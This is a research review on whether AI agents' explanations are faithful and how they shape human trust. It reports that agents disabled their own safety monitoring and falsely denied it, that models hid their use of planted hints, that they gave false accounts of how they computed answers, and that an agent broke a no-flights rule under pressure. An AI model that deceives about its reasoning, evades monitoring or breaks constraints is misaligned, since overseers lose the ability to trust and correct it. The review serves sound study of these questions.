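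Symptom-checker apps illustrate Miller's point that an explainer may want trust while the listener wants to understand. According to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022), the apps give explanations so that users will follow their advice about where to seek care, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

But the maze experiments count against a simple division. An unbroken path is a justification, because it proves that an exit is right no matter how the AI found it. It also informed people, because they could check it. The highlighted words in the beer reviews were explanations, because they were meant to show which words had influenced the AI, yet they made people more likely to accept its mistakes. Whether people could check the account seems to have mattered more than whether it was an explanation or a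 justification, although the tasks were too different to compare directly.

A fair test would give people the same decisions with different accounts, some of them reports of how the agent decided and others arguments that the decision was good. Researchers would then measure whether people accepted the right decisions and whether they could predict the agent's next decision. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

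Two studies come close to testing how explanation and justification differ in their effects. In the experiments on repairing trust in robots, stating the norms behind an action worked better than a mere explanation. This supports the claim that justifications persuade, but restored trust doesn't measure how well people understood the robot. Bansal and colleagues compared the AI's own highlights with phrases that one of the researchers had picked because they were convincing. The choice of highlights made no significant difference to people's accuracy on either the beer or the book reviews, though people preferred the researcher's. This is weak evidence about the claim because the researchers meant to vary the quality of the highlights, not to compare explanation with justification.

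The claim is most plausible if it means that the two kinds of account help with different decisions. Suppose an agent books a train because of a hidden commission. A sound argument for that train still helps the person decide whether to take it, but they would need to know about the commission to predict what the agent will book tomorrow.

### Trust that runs ahead of the evidence

After twenty smooth journeys, the person may stop reading the assistant's messages. On the next trip they are on crutches, and the assistant sends them to a station without a lift. Their trust was reasonable for the journeys they had seen, but they extended it to a situation they had never tested the assistant in.

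Lee and See cite experiments in which people who monitored very reliable automation while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. People were substantially better at detecting later failures after doing the monitored task themselves for ten minutes. This is another reason for the travel assistant to let its user choose between two routes now and then.

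Programmers can also be too confident. Melo cites research in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more confident that their code was secure. A fluent explanation of each suggestion might have made their overconfidence worse.

People also need to know how often the agent is wrong and in which situations, so better explanations of single decisions may not be the best remedy. Lee and See recommend showing the system's past performance and how it depends on circumstances. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes testing whether measured reliability gives people a more accurate level of trust than the agent's own statements of confidence do. For the traveller, "I've planned 40 commutes for you but never a step-free journey" would be more useful than another reason to take the train.

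Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's reasons, for example by having them wait. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct advice. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so tuning an assistant for high trust ratings could lead its users to make worse decisions.

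### Trust lost after a good action

An agent can also lose trust when it does the right thing without explaining why. If the assistant cancels the taxi and the person reaches the meeting on time without hearing about the bridge, they may conclude that it cancels bookings at random. Next time they may reject its advice and get stuck in traffic.

In the 100-decision example, this failure lowers a, the share of right outputs the person accepts, while too much trust raises b, the share of wrong outputs the person accepts. Lowering a by ten percentage points results in 3.2 fewer correct decisions, and raising b by the same amount results in 1.2 fewer. Average trust scores can hide both problems, because the scores of people who trust the agent too much and those who trust it too little may cancel out.

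Lee and See report that a mismatch between what operators expect and what automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. In the research they review, a small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant error, and people were willing to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, add that trust may fall in this way when people have a heavy workload and can't tell what the AI is doing, but they haven't tested the framework they propose.

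The most direct evidence from a modern agent comes from a small study, *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, 2026), in which 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent. Students consistently regretted delegating a task when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result as successful. They gave it plenty of freedom for advice and low-stakes tasks, but wanted to confirm actions that they couldn't undo and other people would see.

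This regret may have had more to do with control than with understanding. A preview lets people refuse, which a later explanation doesn't. The tasks also differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, so the study can't isolate the effect of the preview.

Losing trust in an assistant after a good result can be reasonable. Someone who never learns why the taxi disappeared can't tell whether the assistant was right or lucky, so they have reason to be cautious. If the assistant tells them afterwards that the bridge closed at 8:50, they can check this and see that the assistant had a good reason, though they may still want it to ask first next time.

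## Whether language-model agents can explain what they did

A traffic map can show that the bridge closed at 8:50, but not that the assistant cancelled the taxi because of the closure. If a planning program made the choice by comparing arrival times, its record of the comparison shows the reason for the cancellation. Many agents now leave such choices to a language model, a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and produces its output a word or so at a time. Such a network is opaque, so people depend on what the agent records or writes about its decision.

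### A log, prior reasoning and a later account

An agent built on a language model can offer a log of its actions, the reasoning it wrote before acting (often called its chain of thought), and an account it gives when someone asks:

| | From the travel assistant | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8:50: receives traffic report, cancels taxi, buys train ticket | What information reached the model, and what the agent did | Which information made the difference |
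| Prior reasoning | "By the detour the taxi would be late, so I'll book the train." | What the model wrote down before it chose | Whether this decided the choice, and whether anything else did |
| Later account | "I cancelled the taxi because the bridge had closed." | What the model now gives as its reason | Whether that reason played any part at the time |

The log is the most reliable of these because ordinary software, not the model, writes it. If the assistant claims to have checked the station for a lift and the log contains no such check, the claim is false. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one of OpenAI's agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring. But a log can't settle every dispute. If the ticket website displayed both the arrival time and the commission, the log shows only that the model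 received both.

Reasoning that a language model writes before acting can influence the action, because the model takes the text it has already written into account as it continues. When asked to explain the action afterwards, the model composes its account from the question and whatever it can still see of the conversation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on such accounts, partly because language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs.

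Langley wanted agents to store their reasons when they decide and retrieve them when asked. Reasoning that a language-model agent logged before acting fits this design, unlike an explanation it composes afterward. But a logged reason is genuine only if it helped produce the decision, and researchers have to test whether it did.

### Changing one factor at a time

The usual test is like Johnson's method of rerunning a decision with one factor changed, except that researchers also check whether the agent had named that factor. Suppose they remove the commission on train tickets:

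| | The assistant had named the commission | It had not named the commission |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice changes | The account fits its behaviour | The account left out a real influence |
| Its choice stays the same | The account may include a factor that made no difference | The account fits its behaviour |

The "may" is necessary because a decision can have more than one adequate reason. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore give each factor f two scores, based on n reruns of each kind:

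necessity(f) = (reruns with f changed that give a different choice) / n

sufficiency(f) = (reruns with f kept and other details removed that give the same choice) / n

Suppose the taxi drivers go on strike on the morning the bridge closes. If researchers rerun the morning with the bridge open, the assistant still takes the train, so the closure has a necessity of 0. If they rerun it with the bridge closed but no strike, the assistant also takes the train, so the closure has a sufficiency of 1. A test of necessity alone would wrongly dismiss the closure as a reason.

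Pawar and colleagues tested five models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model matched a client to one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 facts about the client. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was. Each time, it listed the three factors it said had influenced it most. The order of the factors agreed only partly with their measured influence, with average correlations between 0.35 and 0.58 (1 would be perfect agreement). In 57.6% of the adviser cases and 25.8% of the risk ratings, at least one factor the model left out scored higher on necessity than one it listed.

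The gap between the two tasks is partly due to the number of factors left unnamed. After the model names three facts about a client, 15 remain, whereas each prompt contained only three or four risks, usually leaving one at most. With only three reruns per factor, the highest score among the 15 unnamed facts may also exceed the lowest among the three named ones by chance. Still, the results show that people can't rely on the models to name the most important factors. For example, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, although openly harmful requests had more effect on their ratings.

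More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to leave out a factor with a higher sufficiency score, which it did in 76% of adviser cases with no reasoning and 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

### Hints that changed the answer

Another version of the test adds a factor that shouldn't matter. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this approach to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or reworded the reasoning of Claude models, or added mistakes to it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

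Those models answered with fairly short reasoning, if any. Developers have since trained reasoning models to think at length in writing before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for two such models. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't show that an account is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

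Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, so low rates are not inevitable. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

A rough keyword count also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler reason may be that answers are short and nobody had asked the models what influenced them. A keyword count also can't distinguish a hint that the model merely noticed from one that decided its answer. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

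### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Tests like these examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a way to look inside the model by following patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

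Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, its explanation has much the same source as the *Frogger* agent's rationales, which a network learned from people's commentary. Carrying the 1 justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to check that the sum is 95, but it is a false explanation of how the model got there.

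The researchers also examined the reasoning that the model writes before answering. When it needed the square root of 0.64, they found activity representing the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they found no sign of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

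Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because the method captures only a fraction of what the network does. Changing a step inside the network is a more direct test. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step determined the answer.

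This analysis comes closer to establishing a model's reasons than anything the model could write about itself. But in 2025 it took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words, so it was far from able to trace an agent's decision after an hour of searching and booking.

### Reasoning that steers the choice

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasoning before a decision with their later accounts of it. The researchers asked three reasoning models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had one item that the models almost always included, in this example Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's thinking that gave a reason to leave that item out. The share of lists that included the item fell from over 99% to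 between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason, so the written reasoning clearly affected the choice.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Some of the inserted reasons were plausible, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The models mentioned these in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases, depending on the model. Other inserted reasons were absurd declarations of hatred for humans, which the models mentioned in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. When the models didn't mention the inserted reason, they gave new ones, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

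These rates may be too low, because the count appears to include lists that still contained the item. If every admission came from a list that omitted the item, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons would be about 63% instead of 35%. For absurd reasons it would still be only 7%. The experiment is also artificial, since a model's reasoning doesn't normally contain sentences inserted by someone else. Even so, it is a good reason to check the stored reasoning before asking the model for a new explanation.

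The influence of written reasoning has an awkward consequence, because asking for a reason can change the decision. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three fairly small models answer survey questions about affordable housing as if they were residents. The models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a choice. The researchers compared the last two formats with the first:

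| Model | Choices that differed when the reason came second | Choices that differed when the reason came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Some of these differences are random, because the models' settings allowed their answers to vary between runs. Putting the reason first rather than second made only a modest difference for Phi-4, whose changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. The effect on Qwen and Gemma is hard to attribute to chance, and their answers became less supportive of the housing on average.

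The kind of explanation requested can also affect a model's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models' choices between risky options closer to those of an ideally rational decision-maker. When asked for a full mathematical explanation, models often chose less rationally than when asked for one sentence.

A developer therefore can't test the travel assistant with a request for reasons, remove the request to save time, and assume the reasons still explain its bookings. The assistant may make different bookings when it doesn't write a reason first. If it always writes one first, this problem disappears, and the reason may guide the decision.

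### Stated rules that didn't decide the action

Agents usually do what they have just said they will do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had models play poker and state each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. A cruder method, searching the free text for phrases such as "should raise", found contradictions in 22% to 26%, largely because the models mention several options in their reasoning before settling on one. Some apparent unfaithfulness therefore comes from how researchers read the text.

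The step from reasons to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when it needed only 16.7% to break even. It correctly restated its rule, which was to raise the bet if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points. But then it only matched the existing bet, saying its hand had "marginal strength". It misapplied its rule in this way 218 times, and 99.5% of these mistakes were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

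In this example, caution seems to have decided the bet. The model wrote a cautious reason in its full text, so a record that kept only the rule would have given the wrong explanation.

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studies agents that break rules they have acknowledged. In one case, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 09:00 without using air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried again several times. Finally, it wrote that, given the urgency, it had to put the user's arrival first and book a flight "as an exception". When the request contained no signs of urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

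In Jiang and Tang's tests, pressure reduced the share of constraints that GPT-4o respected from 71% to 55%, while its success at the task rose from 61% to 69%. They describe a shift from reasoning by rules to rationalisation. On their scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o scored 4.6 for rationalisation and the smallest model 1.6. GPT-4o itself did the scoring, so these scores need independent confirmation. When asked to criticise its plan before acting, GPT-4o respected slightly fewer constraints.

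"Rationalisation" is a confusing word for the Tokyo case because the agent wrote its reason before it booked the flight. The reason also passes the test of changing a factor, since the agent refused when nothing was urgent. Its account may well be a true explanation, even though it is a bad justification. The score measures whether an agent recognises a rule and argues its way around it, but not whether that argument caused the action.

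### Predicting a model from its explanations

One test that Langley and colleagues proposed in 2017 was whether an agent's answers help people predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to 18 models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models are less easily swayed by them.

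Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Other models then predicted how it would judge a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they add 9 of the 30 missing percentage points, which counts as a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

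To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the leading models of each family, the average gain was 30% to 36% with their own explanations and 28% to 33% with the substitutes. A model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but the substitutes provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

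Some explanations were also seriously misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models gave the wrong answer after seeing the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, which is discouraging for agents meant to explain their actions by citing the norms they follow.

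Models, not people, made the predictions in this study. Hong and Roth also had human users make predictions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive.

### What a plausible reason is worth

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) proposes a standard for judging such evidence. Predicting a decision means getting the choice right, and generating a rationale means giving a coherent, plausible account of it. Explaining a decision requires an account that tracks what produced the decision. A plausible reason is therefore evidence of rationale generation but not of explanation.

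The paper is about language models that explain *people's* decisions, but the distinction also applies to models' accounts of their own. To support the stronger claim that a model has explained a decision, researchers have to specify what its account should capture and choose evidence that bears on it. They must also show that the model succeeds where one that only tells plausible stories would fail, and limit their claim to the kinds of decisions they tested. For example, if a model attributes someone's refusal of a gamble to a dislike of losses, researchers could present the same outcomes as gains and see whether the person's choice changes.

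Mayne and colleagues used substitute explanations to test whether models' own explanations were more than plausible stories. The models' own explanations passed, but narrowly. The models deserve some credit for explaining their judgements in this experiment, though far less than the full gain would suggest.

Defenders of models' explanations reply that people's reports are selective too, and sometimes invented afterwards. When we ask people for their reasons, we want to know which considerations mattered to them, not what their neurons did, and some hold that we should ask no more of a machine. This is the right kind of answer to expect, but it can still be false. If the assistant would have cancelled the taxi for the commission alone, even with the bridge open and every other road clear, then the bridge closure didn't decide the matter. Wenshuo Wang adds that psychologists treat people's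 reports as evidence to be checked, not as direct access to causes, so the comparison with humans supports testing models too.

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, defend after-the-fact reasons on other grounds. They argue that when an official answers to a court or the public, people judge the explanation the official offers, not hidden mental processes. After they trained three models further on rules of thumb that favoured breaking social norms, the reasons the models gave shifted from following safety rules to self-interest. An auditor can therefore use logged reasons from many decisions to notice that training has changed how an agent justifies itself. Those reasons are much weaker evidence about a single decision, and even courts compare an official's explanation with documents and other witnesses.

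### Answering from the record

A developer can bring the travel assistant closer to Langley's requirement by having it record its options and main reason before every booking, and answer later questions from that record. The developer would still have to test whether the recorded reasons are the real ones, which takes more than one rerun because a language model can choose differently each time. If the assistant cancels the taxi in 10 out of 10 reruns with the bridge closed and in only 1 out of 10 with it open, the closure very probably made the difference. If it also cancels in 9 out of 10 with the bridge open, something other than the closure led it to cancel. An auditor would need these numbers even though the traveller doesn't at 8:50.

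Even a careful developer can test only the influences they think of, and a language model may respond to anything in its input, including the order in which the railway's website displays its tickets. A conventional planner, by contrast, compares plans by criteria that its developers can list. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that irrelevant changes to a prompt can also alter a model's explanations. A different answer in a rerun therefore doesn't always mean that the researchers have found a reason.
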